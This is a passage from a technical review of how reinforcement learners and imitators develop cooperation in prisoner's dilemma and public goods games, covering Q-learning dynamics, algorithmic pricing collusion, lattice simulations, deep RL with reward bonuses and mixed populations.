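One accident is enough to reverse the preference when α is above one third. Cooperation may still recover, and the border that Ding and colleagues calculated is somewhat higher. Their formula, α = b/(1 + b − γ²), gives a limit of 0.51 at γ = 0.9, 0.36 at γ = 0.8 and 0.23 at γ = 0.57. The formula rests on a conjecture about which patterns of behaviour compete at the border, but it matches the simulations well.

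Exploration has no consistent effect on cooperation. When Ding and colleagues switched it off after four million rounds, each pair became stuck in one pattern. They found that, at α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, exploration had raised cooperation when the temptation b was small and lowered it when b was larger.

The same combination of a small α and a large γ favours cooperation among learners on a lattice, according to *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024).

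### When the players have different information

So far, both agents have seen both moves. Zheng and colleagues report that the way cooperation develops depends on what the agents perceive, and that behaviour is especially varied when the two agents have different information.

Suppose one agent remembers both agents' moves and the other remembers only its own. The second agent can't tell whether its partner has just cooperated, so it can neither reward cooperation nor punish defection. The better-informed agent loses nothing later by defecting now, so its best policy is always to defect. Once it does, the other agent does best to defect too. Reciprocity can last only if each agent's partner can see what it did and the agent cares about the response.

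### Starting values and noise

Always defecting is stable at every discount factor. Even where win-stay, lose-shift is stable too, two learners may never reach it.

*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes one route from defection to cooperation. Suppose that two agents have identical estimates, start by defecting in every state and do not explore. With b = 0.2 and γ = 0.9:

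1. Both defect and earn 0, so Q(DD, D) shrinks. When it falls below Q(DD, C), both switch to cooperating after mutual defection.
2. This takes them to state CC, where both still prefer to defect. They now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and Q(CC, D) approaches 4.7.
3. Neither has yet cooperated in state CC, so Q(CC, C) is still at its starting value. If that value is above 4.7, both will eventually prefer to cooperate there. They are then playing win-stay, lose-shift, and Q(CC, C) climbs to 10.

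If Q(CC, C) had started at 2, the agents would have kept alternating, earning an average of 0.5 a round. The paper proves that agents reach cooperation under three assumptions, and in its simulations they do not reach it if any of the three fails.

#### Finite batches

An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting values that lead to it. Barfuss and Meylahn measured the basins of all three equilibria in two versions of the game, one with T = 1.5 and S = −0.2 and one with T = 1.25 and S = −0.25. Their agents used Expected SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that values the next state by what the agent will earn there on average, including its random moves, instead of by its best action.

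If both agents know each other's policy and switch at once to the best reply, at most 4 of the 256 possible pairs of policies lead to win-stay, lose-shift. This outcome is much more common when the agents move their estimates only part of the way at each step. With infinitely large batches, up to 40 to 50 per cent of random starting points led to it when the learning rate α and the exploration rate ε were both below about 0.1.

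The researchers then replaced the infinite batch with a finite one of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, with α = 0.3, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. More than 80 per cent of 1,000 pairs of agents ended up playing win-stay, lose-shift, about twice the highest share without noise.

Noise can lead these agents to lasting cooperation because remembering the last round creates a stable cooperative state, which the one-shot game lacks. Barfuss and Meylahn suspect that chance errors dislodge agents from always defecting and from Grim more easily than from win-stay, lose-shift. In their simulations, the share of pairs always defecting or playing Grim rose at first and then fell, while the share playing win-stay, lose-shift kept growing. Barfuss and Meylahn do not have a theory of the noise itself.

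Noise does not make up for poor settings of the other parameters. Cooperation stayed low at ε = 0.3, and the agents took longer to learn to cooperate when they explored too little.

#### Gradual updating

Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, show that the speed of updating can change the basins of attraction even without noise. Their agents keep the same policy for a whole batch, calculate new estimates, and then move their current estimates a fraction α of the way towards the new ones. The value of α affects which equilibrium the agents reach, but not which equilibria exist.

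The reason is that gradual updating takes account of how much better one action is than another. Suppose that one agent plays Grim and the other always defects. After mutual cooperation, the first prefers cooperating by 0.5 and the second prefers defecting by 0.5. With b = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, and leaving out exploration, a long batch teaches them that:

- against a constant defector, defecting is better by 0.2;
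- against Grim, cooperating is better by 8.8.

If both players replace their estimates completely, they swap policies. If both instead move their estimates a tenth of the way to the new values, the Grim player's preference for cooperating shrinks from 0.5 to 0.43, and the defector's preference changes from 0.5 for defecting to 0.43 for cooperating. Both then prefer to cooperate, so both play Grim.

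With γ = 0.2, cooperating against Grim is better than defecting by only 0.05. The Grim player stops playing Grim after about 12 batches, before the defector would have switched to cooperating at about 23, so both end up defecting. Slower updating therefore favors whichever equilibrium is supported by larger differences in value, which may be the uncooperative one.

Martucci and colleagues worked out bounds on the sizes of the basins for Grim and for always defecting. Their simulations agreed with these bounds when the learning rate α was small, and the same differences in value remained a useful guide at intermediate rates.

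### Pricing algorithms

Cooperation between two learners can harm everyone else. Suppose that two online shops sell the same product, which costs them 10, to 100 customers who buy from the cheaper shop or split evenly if the prices are equal. Each shop can charge 20 or 16:

| | The other charges 20 | The other charges 16 |
|---|---|---|
| **A shop charges 20** | 500 | 0 |
| **A shop charges 16** | 600 | 300 |

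This is a prisoner's dilemma between the shops, where cooperating means charging 20. Win-stay, lose-shift sustains the high price if γ is above 0.5, because a shop that cuts its price gains 100, then loses 200 in a one-round price war before both prices go back up. Each round at the high price costs the customers 400 more in total than a round at the low price.

Economists call it algorithmic collusion when firms' software learns to cooperate without any agreement between the firms. Martucci and colleagues cite simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which independent Q-learners reached collusive outcomes in a repeated pricing game.

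According to the folk theorem for repeated games, if players are patient enough, almost any combination of payoffs can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the worst that the others could force on them. Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* that Q-learners with limited memory can learn to play equilibria that give approximately any of these payoffs. They obtained similar results for a family of learning rules that includes a form of replicator dynamics, so collusion does not depend on Q-learning in particular.

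The theorem for Q-learning is only local. It guarantees that agents whose estimates start close enough to an equilibrium's will very probably stay with that equilibrium. The equilibria include competitive outcomes as well as collusive ones, and the theorem does not establish how likely agents are to end up near any of them. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues leave the size of the basins of attraction as an open problem, and the calculation by Martucci and colleagues solves part of it for only one simple game.

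Another limit is the time that learning takes. Martucci and colleagues report an objection by den Boer and colleagues (2026) that the collusion found by Calvano and colleagues takes implausibly long to develop. In simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn, agents that updated after every round needed on the order of a million rounds to reach high levels of cooperation, and agents that learned in batches needed on the order of 100,000. For shops that change their prices once an hour, a million rounds would take about 114 years and 100,000 rounds about 11 years. If they change prices every minute, a million rounds would take about two years and 100,000 rounds about ten weeks.

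A firm's algorithm would also have to do well against rivals that use different software, but most of these results come from two copies of the same learner. High prices don't always mean that algorithms are punishing each other for price cuts. The agents in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) have no memory of past play, yet they cooperate for long spells because of the outdated estimates described in the previous section. Den Boer and Meylahn argued in 2024 that researchers still need a proper definition of algorithmic collusion.

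## What changes when learners replace imitators in a population?

Two Q-learners can sustain cooperation because each one's next move depends on the other's last move. In a population, each player meets several others, who are also responding to their own neighbours. Researchers usually study this on a lattice, where imitators using the Fermi rule can sustain cooperation by forming clusters. Learners, if they cooperate at all, mostly do so without clusters. The outcome depends on what each learner can see and what the modeller rewards.

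### Why clusters help copiers more than learners

The review *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (2013) describes the standard public goods game on a square grid. Each player forms a group with its four nearest neighbours and also belongs to each neighbour's group, so it plays in five groups at once. A cooperator contributes 1 to each group.

Suppose that r = 4.4, and that cooperators fill one half of a large grid and defectors the other half, with a straight boundary between them. Adding up the five games gives these payoffs:

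| Player | Earns now | Would earn by switching |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator far from the boundary | 17.0 | 17.6 |
| Cooperator on the boundary | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Defector on the boundary | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Defector far from the boundary | 0 | −0.6 |

The cooperator on the boundary earns more than the defector next to it because it shares most of its groups with other cooperators. Under the Fermi rule with β = 1, the defector copies that cooperator with probability 0.99, so the cooperators' territory grows. On a straight boundary, this happens whenever r is above about 2.3.

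Defectors can still survive. A single defector surrounded by cooperators earns 17.6, while its four neighbours earn 15.2 each, so they tend to copy it. The new defectors then share groups with one another and earn less. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPPO-LCR*, simulated this game on a grid of 200 by 200 players. At r = 4.4, the population of copiers settled at about 76 per cent cooperators, with defectors in thin strands between the cooperators.

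A learner compares its own two actions, and the last column of the table shows why the cluster doesn't help it. Each unit in a pot returns 0.88 to the contributor, so a player who defects saves 0.12 in each of its five groups, or 0.6 in total. In general, defecting earns 5 − r more than cooperating, both in the middle of a cluster and at its edge.

Simulations of a simpler rule support this. Under myopic best response, a player chooses whichever action gives the highest payoff against its neighbours' current actions. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks*, found that networks have little effect on such players and in most cases don't promote cooperation. The exception was coordination games on lattices. Players in these games do best by matching their neighbours, so clusters can form and spread. *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked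 Social Dilemmas* (2026) describes checkerboard patterns of alternating cooperators and defectors in the snowdrift game.

These players consider only the current round. A learner with a high discount factor γ could still benefit from cooperating if its neighbours respond to its actions and its state lets it detect their response.

### Learners that see only their own last action

In many models, known as self-regarding, the agent's state is just its own previous move, so it can't reciprocate. Fan, Song and colleagues report in *Incorporating social payoff into reinforcement learning promotes cooperation* that most studies have found that Q-learning fails to produce cooperation in well-mixed populations or on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours.

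In *Oscillatory evolution of collective behavior in evolutionary games played with reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) studied 10,000 agents of this kind without spatial structure. In each round, one randomly chosen agent plays against all the others, and only that agent updates its estimates. Mutual cooperation pays 6 and mutual defection pays 2. Cooperating against a defector pays b, and defecting against a cooperator pays 6 + b. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when b is below 2 and a snowdrift game when b is between 2 and 6.

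In almost all cases, average cooperation was close to what the replicator equation predicts. In a prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.5 and an exploration rate of ε = 0.02, cooperation fell to one per cent, the level that random exploration alone produces.

In the snowdrift game with b = 4, the replicator equation predicts that the population will settle at one third cooperators. Among learners, cooperation instead rose sharply at regular intervals and fell back to near that level in between, so average cooperation was slightly higher than predicted.

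The replicator equation can't produce such cycles with two behaviours. Its only variable is the share of cooperators, and that share determines the direction of change. Q-learners' next actions also depend on their estimates, which can differ when the share is the same.

Zhang and colleagues found that the bursts became larger and less frequent as γ rose, and smaller and more frequent as the learning rate α rose. More exploration made them larger and more frequent. At γ = 0, noise hid them. They also faded when the payoffs put the predicted share of cooperators close to one half.

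### Learners that see what their neighbours do

In *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, each learner sees whether cooperators were a majority, a minority or exactly half of its four neighbours, so it has three states and, with two actions, six estimates. The study compared 10,000 such learners with copiers, and with learners who could also opt out of the game for a fixed payoff of 1. The learners used α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, and each judged its actions only by the group centred on itself.

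| Rule | Cooperation appears when r exceeds | r/N |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi rule (β = 10) | 4.59 | 0.92 |
| Q-learning | 3.29 | 0.66 |
| Q-learning with the option to opt out | 2.02 | 0.40 |

The copiers updated one at a time, while the learners updated all at once. When the copiers also updated all at once, their threshold rose to 4.80, so the difference in timing does not explain the learners' advantage.

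Just above their threshold, about 13 per cent of the imitators cooperated, in clusters that kept changing shape. Cooperating learners were scattered evenly across the grid.

The researchers explain the scattered cooperation by what happens when most of a learner's neighbours defect. At r = 3.32, the learner's payoffs from its own group are:

| Cooperating neighbours | Learner cooperates | Learner defects |
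|---|---|---|
| None | −0.34 | 0 |
| One | 0.33 | 0.66 |

Defecting gives the higher payoff in both rows. But if defecting drives away the one cooperating neighbour, the learner ends up in the first row, where it earns nothing. A far-sighted learner that expects this will sometimes cooperate to avoid it. In the simulations, a typical learner's estimates for the two actions stayed close in this state. The estimate for defection was usually higher, but the estimate for cooperation sometimes exceeded it, more often at a higher r.

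#### Opting out

The lower threshold for learners who can opt out is close to 2 because, if nobody defects, each contributor earns r − 1, which beats the fixed payoff of 1 for opting out only if r is above 2. The simulated threshold was 2.02.

Opting out also makes groups smaller. If r = 2.11, one neighbour contributes and the other three stay out, a learner earns 1.11 by contributing, 1.06 by defecting and 1 by staying out. In a group of two, there is no dilemma when r is above 2. The figure of 0.40 for r/N is based on groups of five, so it overstates how strong a dilemma these learners overcame.

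Cooperation fell as r increased from 2.13 to 2.50, a range in which about half the learners stayed out. The researchers attribute the fall to learners wavering between defecting and staying out, which made their neighbours' behaviour harder to predict. In the same range, cooperation was highest at an intermediate value of γ.

#### When position matters to learners

Zheng and colleagues report a 2025 finding by Wang, Shi and Zhou that clusters help learners only if the neighbourhood in which they play overlaps with the one in which they learn. *Cooperation enhanced by the difference between interaction and learning neighborhoods* (2007) found almost the opposite for copiers. It kept the players' game partners fixed and varied the set of people they could copy, and cooperation rose when the two sets differed.

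The interaction network can also matter when learners can choose their partners. In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents controlled by neural networks learn both whether to cooperate and which neighbours on a grid to interact with, and their learned choice of neighbours strengthens cooperation. For fixed networks, Ezaki and Masuda (2017) showed in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* that a simple Bush–Mosteller learner approximately reproduces the conditions under which networks do and don't raise cooperation in human experiments.

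Some learners form patterns other than clusters. Zheng and colleagues describe a study of public goods games on hypergraphs, networks whose links join whole groups instead of pairs. As r/N rose, cooperation jumped first to a medium level and then to a high one. A checkerboard pattern of cooperators and defectors helped the first jump and hindered the second.

### How much information is best?

More detailed states let a learner respond more precisely but give it more to learn. Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, tested this trade-off in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1.1, 1, 0 and −0.1. They put 2,500 learners on a grid and gave each between 1 and 12 neighbours. A learner's state was the number of neighbours who had cooperated, so its Q-table had 4 entries with one neighbour and 26 with twelve. Each simulation ran for two million rounds.

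Cooperation was highest with three neighbours. It remained modest even then, because the average learner still valued defecting more in every state. The learners behaved differently as the number of neighbours grew:

- With one neighbour, learners defected almost all the time and cooperated only when they explored.
- With two, they cooperated for about 8 rounds at a time and defected for about 20.
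- With three, they cooperated for about 6 rounds at a time and defected for about 15.
- With twelve, they usually went back to defecting after a single round of cooperation, and they switched actions in 14 per cent of rounds.

Ku and colleagues conclude that learners with few neighbours know too little, while those with many have too many states to learn about. Their tests with different learning rates support the second claim. A higher learning rate α reduced cooperation in small neighbourhoods but increased it in large ones, where a learner visits many states so rarely that it needs to learn more from each visit. Lowering γ to 0.7 or below nearly eliminated cooperation in neighbourhoods of every size.

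The number of neighbours affects reciprocity as well as information. With twelve neighbours, one player's move is only a twelfth of what each neighbour sees, so neighbours have less reason to respond to it. With one neighbour, the player a learner is watching may be watching someone else, which happens three times out of four if each player picks its neighbour independently from the four nearest. Reciprocity is then hard to establish however well the learners use their information. An experiment that changed what players see but kept the same partners would separate these effects.

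Ku and colleagues repeated the simulations on scale-free networks, where most players have few neighbours and a few hubs have very many. Cooperation peaked among players with four neighbours, and the hubs almost always defected. When players copy each other, hubs are usually the strongest cooperators, because many neighbours copy a cooperating hub with a high payoff, and their cooperation raises its payoff further. Whether hubs cooperate is therefore a sign of whether a population is copying or learning.

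Studies of copiers had already found that cooperation does best in medium-sized neighbourhoods, but for a different reason. Among copiers, large neighbourhoods break up the compact clusters that protect cooperators. Ku and colleagues found no obvious spatial pattern among learners.

### Deep reinforcement learning

A table of estimates becomes impractical when an agent can observe many things, so deep reinforcement learning replaces it with a neural network. The network turns the agent's observations into estimates or into probabilities of taking each action.

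The MAPPO-LCR study starts from a standard method called MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimization). It uses two networks:

1. The first, the actor, chooses the actions. It receives an agent's last action, the number of cooperators in the agent's own group and the share of cooperators in the whole population, and gives a probability of cooperating. All 40,000 agents use the same actor.
2. The second, the critic, sees the whole grid during training and predicts how much reward to expect.
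3. If an action brings more than the critic predicted, training makes it more likely. If it brings less, training makes it less likely. Once an action's probability has changed by 20 per cent in one update, a further change brings no extra credit, which keeps learning stable.

*GRPO-GCC* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a second study from the same research group, uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced to improve its language models' mathematical reasoning. GRPO has no critic. Instead, each agent samples eight candidate actions and compares each one's payoff with the average of the eight. Above-average actions become more likely, and a penalty discourages large departures from a saved earlier version of the policy.

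Both studies start with cooperators filling one half of the grid and defectors the other half. The shares of cooperators at the end were:

| Rule | r = 4.0 | r = 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi rule | under 60% | about 76% |
| Q-learning | about 41% | just under 50% |
| Deep learning with the game's own payoffs | about 0% (GRPO) | 0% (MAPPO) |
| Deep learning with a bonus for cooperation | over 90% (GRPO-GCC) | 100% (MAPPO-LCR) |

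Without a bonus, the more sophisticated learners cooperated least. MAPPO and GRPO both ended in full defection when r was below 5 and in full cooperation when it was above 5. Defecting earns 5 − r more than cooperating, so these agents learned whichever action gave them the higher payoff, which in a social dilemma is defection. MAPPO's agents could see how many of their neighbours cooperated and had a discount factor of 0.99, but information and foresight alone did not lead them to reciprocate.

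Making MAPPO's choices more random produced some cooperation below r = 5, but it also delayed full cooperation above r = 5. A high temperature has the same effect on a Q-learning agent.

Some of the Q-learners' cooperation at low r may come from failing to learn which action has the higher payoff. About 30 per cent of them cooperated at r = 3, but no more than 60 per cent did so at r = 6, where contributing has the higher payoff.

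The comparison between copiers and Q-learners can also give the opposite result. In these two studies, copiers began to cooperate at an r of about 3.6 or 3.7, well below the 4.59 in the earlier public goods study. One likely reason is that the earlier study placed cooperators and defectors at random, so copiers had to form protective clusters first, whereas here the copiers began with a single cluster of 20,000 cooperators. At r = 4.0, the comparison would therefore favour learners in the earlier study and copiers in the later two.

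### Bonuses that change the game

MAPPO-LCR and GRPO-GCC outperform both the Fermi rule and Q-learning because their agents receive different payoffs, while the copiers and Q-learners in the comparisons play the original game.

#### A bonus for local cooperation

In MAPPO-LCR, each agent receives an additional reward of 3 × (cooperators in its own group)/4. The count includes the agent, so cooperating adds 0.75 to its reward. The agent's action in that round doesn't change the part of the bonus that comes from its neighbours.

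At r = 4.4, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 0.6 and the bonus raises it by 0.75, so cooperating is the better choice even for an agent that ignores future payoffs. The agents face the same immediate incentive as players in an ordinary public goods game with r = 5.15, where agents trained with plain MAPPO would also cooperate.

With a bonus weight of ζ, cooperating is better than defecting when r is above 5 − ζ/4, which is 4.25 for the ζ = 3 used in the main experiments. In the simulations, all 50 runs ended in full defection at r = 4.3, where cooperating is better by only 0.05, and all 50 ended in full cooperation at r = 4.4.

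The bonus changes an agent's incentives, because these come from its total reward. Yang and colleagues say that the bonus leaves the original game structure unchanged, which is true of the groups and the pots, but they also warn that a very large ζ weakens the meaning of the game's payoffs.

Learning can move a population out of full defection, which copying can't do because there are no cooperators to copy. When every agent started as a defector and r was 4.7, MAPPO-LCR reached full cooperation within 90 iterations. Its untrained network chose actions partly at random, so agents tried cooperating, and the bonus then led them to settle on cooperation.

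#### A bonus that depends on the whole population

GRPO-GCC multiplies each cooperator's payoff by 1 + g(1 − g), where g is the share of cooperators in the whole population. The bonus is 25 per cent when half the population cooperates and zero when everyone or nobody cooperates.

The effect is easy to calculate if cooperators and defectors are randomly mixed:

1. Each of a cooperator's five groups contains the cooperator and, on average, 4g others who cooperate. Its total payoff is r(1 + 4g) − 5.
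2. A defector's total payoff is 4rg.
3. At r = 4 and g = 0.5, the cooperator earns 7 and the defector 8.
4. The bonus raises the cooperator's 7 to 8.75, so cooperating now pays more.

When half the population cooperates, the bonus makes cooperating the better choice if r is above 3.57. The simulations began with half the agents cooperating, and cooperation took off at r = 3.6. It then rises until the bonus has shrunk so much that both actions pay the same. These levels are close to what the simulations produced:

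| r | Level at which both actions pay the same | Reported cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 85% | about 85% |
| 4.0 | 92% | over 90% |
| 4.6 | 98% | about 98% |

The new payoffs alone therefore predict both where cooperation begins and what level it reaches. GRPO only has to find the action with the higher payoff, as it does without the bonus.

The reported levels are not entirely consistent, because the paper's confidence intervals from 50 runs are much lower, at 5 to 22 per cent for r = 3.6 and 41 to 67 per cent for r = 4.0.

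#### What a fair comparison would need

Other studies change the reward in similar ways. Fan and colleagues add a social payoff to the learner's own. In *Local and global stimuli in reinforcement learning*, learners sustain cooperation when they judge their actions by the whole neighbourhood's results, but not when they judge them by their own. Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, note that most Q-learning models with reputation modify the payoffs, add reputation to the agent's state or change some other part of the model. Adding reputation to the state gives the learner more information about the same game, whereas modifying the payoffs creates a different game.

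A bonus can still be reasonable. An engineer who wants artificial agents to cooperate may reward them however they like, and a model of people who care about their neighbours should include that concern in their payoffs. But a comparison of learning with copying needs to give copiers the same payoffs as learners.

It is hard to guess how much the MAPPO-LCR bonus would help imitators. At r = 4.4, it would widen a cooperator's payoff lead over a defector on a straight boundary from 4.7 to 6.9. But a single defector surrounded by cooperators would still earn 2.4 more than its neighbours, because the defector and its four neighbours would all receive the same bonus.

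## What happens when copying and learning operate together?

The comparisons so far put copiers in one population and learners in another. A real population probably contains both, because people differ in what they know. *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators* (2026) suggests that people who can't reliably judge their own payoffs may copy others who appear successful.

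In some models, copiers and learners share a population, or each player both copies and learns. In others, individuals learn during their lives, while selection changes how the next generation learns.

### Copiers and introspective players together

In *Heterogeneous update mechanisms in evolutionary games*, Amaral and Javarone (2017) gave a fixed share of players the introspection rule, under which a player compares its payoff with what its other action would have earned. The rest used the Fermi rule, and β was 10 for everyone. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1, defecting against a cooperator gave the defector T, and the other two outcomes gave 0.

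Let s be the share of introspective players, A the payoff gap between cooperating and defecting, and p = 1/(1 + exp(−βA)). If everyone mixes at random, the share of cooperators x changes at the rate

dx/dt = (1 − s) × x(1 − x) tanh(βA/2) + s × (p − x)

The first term is the Fermi dynamics from the first section. The second pulls the population towards p, the rate at which introspective players would cooperate if the gap stayed the same. Solving the equation for T = 1.2 gives these long-run levels:

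| Share of introspective players | Cooperators |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 100% | 34% |

A few introspective players make a large difference because they keep going back to cooperation, which gives the copiers cooperators to copy. The mixed population never cooperates more than introspective players do on their own. Cooperation is also high because exploited cooperators lose nothing in this game. If they lost 0.2, the figure in the last row would be 12 per cent.

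On a grid, copiers alone sustain cooperation in clusters until T reaches about 1.04. For T between 0.8 and 1.04, Amaral and Javarone found that some mixtures of copiers and learners cooperated less than either kind of player did alone.

The payoffs at T = 1 show how this can happen. An introspective player surrounded by four cooperators earns 4 whatever it does, so it defects half the time. When it does, each of its neighbours earns at most 3, and a copier among them will almost certainly copy the defector. Defecting copiers were most common when about 20 per cent of the players were introspective. The same drop in cooperation appeared on triangular grids and on random and scale-free networks.

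In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be a Double-Edged Sword for Cooperation on Higher-Order Networks*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) mixed Fermi copiers with reinforcement learners. The learners lowered cooperation when the dilemma was weak and raised it when the dilemma was strong. A likely reason is that copiers can sustain cooperation by themselves when the dilemma is weak, so learners mainly disrupt it, but copiers alone stop cooperating entirely when the dilemma is strong.

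#### Adding tit-for-tat

Some mixed populations cooperate more than populations using either rule alone, but the clearest examples pair an adaptive rule with tit-for-tat. *Emergence of cooperation in a population with bimodal response behaviors* (2022) mixes Fermi copiers with tit-for-tat players and finds that cooperation is highest when neither group is too large. *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality* (2024) puts Q-learners and tit-for-tat players on a grid and also finds that mixing greatly increases cooperation.

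Tit-for-tat neighbours can change which action earns more. Suppose a player has four neighbours, m of whom play tit-for-tat while the others always cooperate. With the textbook payoffs, a player who always cooperates earns 12 a round. A player who always defects earns 5 a round from each constant cooperator and, after the first round, 1 from each tit-for-tat player, for a total of 20 − 4m. Cooperating therefore earns more when m is 3 or 4.

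Tit-for-tat players only repeat their partner's last move, so they don't respond to the changed payoffs. When the whole population played tit-for-tat, cooperation stayed near one half. Fermi copiers do respond to the payoffs, and the 2022 study attributes most of the rise in cooperation to them.

A player can also use different rules for different decisions. In a public goods model by Zheng and colleagues, players use Q-learning to decide whether to take part, and those who take part use copying to decide whether to contribute.

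### When players can copy each other's rules

In these models, each player's rule or mix of rules stays the same. If rules can spread too, the rule that produces the most cooperation may be displaced. *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) tested two copying rules against each other on a grid. Under the first, players always copy their best-paid neighbour, and under the second, they copy with a probability proportional to the payoff difference. The second rule displaced the first, and cooperation fell rapidly.

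*Imitate or innovate* (Danku, Wang and Szolnoki, 2018) lets copying and introspection compete as learning rules in games where at least some players can do well by cooperating. It leaves out the prisoner's dilemma because the population would have ended in defection. A player passes its rule on to a neighbour with the Fermi probability, so a rule spreads if its users earn more than their neighbours.

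Introspection took over in most snowdrift games, where it produces a checkerboard of cooperators and defectors. Copying generally did better in stag hunts, where uniform groups compete for space. Subtracting a small amount from introspective players' payoffs had a more complex effect than just favouring copying. At one setting, raising the temptation T changed the winning rule from copying to introspection, back to copying and then to introspection again.

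Rules and actions change at the same time in these models, so a rule's success depends on who happens to be nearby when its users meet a rival. Other researchers separate the two processes.

### Learning within a lifetime

Tanabe and Masuda (2011), in *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels*, simulated 500 players. In each generation, every pair plays 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0. As in aspiration dynamics, players tend to switch after earning less than their aspiration level, but here that level moves a fraction h of the way towards each new payoff. Players make a mistake in 2 per cent of rounds.

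After each generation, the Fermi rule compares two players' average payoffs over all 99,800 rounds. One of them then copies the other's h and starting aspiration level, with small random changes, but not anything the other has learned.

The simulations begin with players who defect, do not learn (h = 0) and have aspirations below 0, so they are satisfied with any payoff. A player whose aspiration lies between 2 and 4 plays win-stay, lose-shift, but the population can't reach that range without learning. Selection raises the starting aspiration only to about 2, the payoff for mutual defection, because a lone player who is dissatisfied with 2 does worse than the others.

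Learning provides a way across. Suppose that two players with h = 0.1 have been defecting for so long that both expect 2, and that they always switch when dissatisfied. One mistake is then enough to bring them to cooperation:

| Round | First player | Second player | Aspirations afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates by mistake, earns 0 | Defects, earns 5 | 1.80 and 2.30 |
| 2 | Defects, earns 2 | Defects, earns 2 | 1.82 and 2.27 |
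| 3 | Defects, earns 5 | Cooperates, earns 0 | 2.14 and 2.04 |
| 4 | Defects, earns 2 | Defects, earns 2 | 2.12 and 2.04 |
| 5 | Cooperates, earns 4 | Cooperates, earns 4 | 2.31 and 2.23 |

By round 4, neither player is still satisfied with a payoff of 2, so both switch. The route works only if h is below about 0.18, because a faster learner lowers its expectations too far after being exploited.

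Evolution then went through three stages:

1. Learning spread. The average h passed 0.1 after about 26,000 generations.
2. The starting aspiration crept up, because players who start higher need fewer rounds to reach cooperation. It passed 2 after about 376,000 generations.
3. Players now played win-stay, lose-shift from the beginning, and the learning rate fell.

Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, in which individuals first learn a useful behaviour and selection later makes it innate. After the third stage, h drifted at random, but it stayed low when Tanabe and Masuda reduced players' payoffs for learning.

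Tanabe and Masuda ran only five simulations for each setting, and their result holds only under some conditions. Without mistakes, two learners who expect a payoff of 2 or less never leave mutual defection. If players err in 10 per cent of rounds, cooperation is no longer stable. A high cost of learning can also stop the process at the first stage. A single learner has no advantage over players who never learn, because it needs another learner to cooperate with.

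### Learning for oneself or for the pair

A learning rule must also specify what the learner is trying to increase. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) compares two such objectives. Under both, players base each move on what happened in the last round and occasionally consider a small random change to their strategy.

- **Selfish learners** adopt the change if it raises their own payoff.
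- **Fairness-mediated team learners** (FMTL) adopt it if it raises the pair's total payoff, as long as the two players are earning about the same. The more unequal their payoffs, the more often these learners judge a change by whether it narrows the gap.

In a donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, only about 6 per cent of pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection. When one learner in a pair used FMTL, most pairs cooperated.

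When both players defect, they earn the same, so the FMTL player tries to raise their total payoff and sometimes cooperates. It loses by doing so at first. But once it is at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects, the selfish partner gains more than it loses by cooperating, and so learns to cooperate.

#### Which rule spreads?

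McAvoy and colleagues calculated what each rule earns against itself and against the other after a given number of learning steps. They put these four payoffs into the replicator equation, so that x stands for the share of players with a particular learning rule:

| Learning steps before rules compete | Outcome in the donation game |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | Selfish learning takes over |
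| About 20 to 60 | Either rule can take over, depending on how common it is at the start |
| More than about 60 | FMTL takes over, even from a very small share |

With few steps, the FMTL player's early cooperation has lowered its payoff but has not yet changed its partner's behaviour. The player needs to care about both total payoff and fairness, because players who cared only about the total were exploited, and those who cared only about fairness ended up with equal but low payoffs.

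Selfish learning can survive in some games where players do best by taking different actions. In these games, two selfish learners may settle into an arrangement where one always earns more than the other but their average payoff is as high as possible. The replicator equation depends only on average payoffs, so being fairer doesn't help FMTL spread.

The result covers only two learning rules, and a third might defeat FMTL. FMTL players also need to know what their partner earns, which is as demanding as the Fermi rule's requirement. Selfish learning does not always end in defection. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), selfish learners adapt to a whole population instead of one partner. When some learn more slowly than others, they reach generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and sometimes forgives defection. The slow learners keep reciprocating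 while the fast ones turn to defection, and the population then recovers.

McAvoy and colleagues also looked at an experiment in which people unknowingly played against either a generous or an extortionate computer program. Always cooperating would have earned people the most against either program. It would have given both sides equal payoffs in the generous case, but the extortionate program would have kept most of the gains. People cooperated in about 31 per cent of the first three rounds. By the last three, they cooperated 85 per cent of the time with the generous program and 33 per cent with the extortionate one. Fairness could explain the difference, but so could an attempt to teach an extortionate partner to behave better. The difference disappeared when people knew in advance that they were playing a computer, which fits both explanations.

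### How much noise does selection favour?

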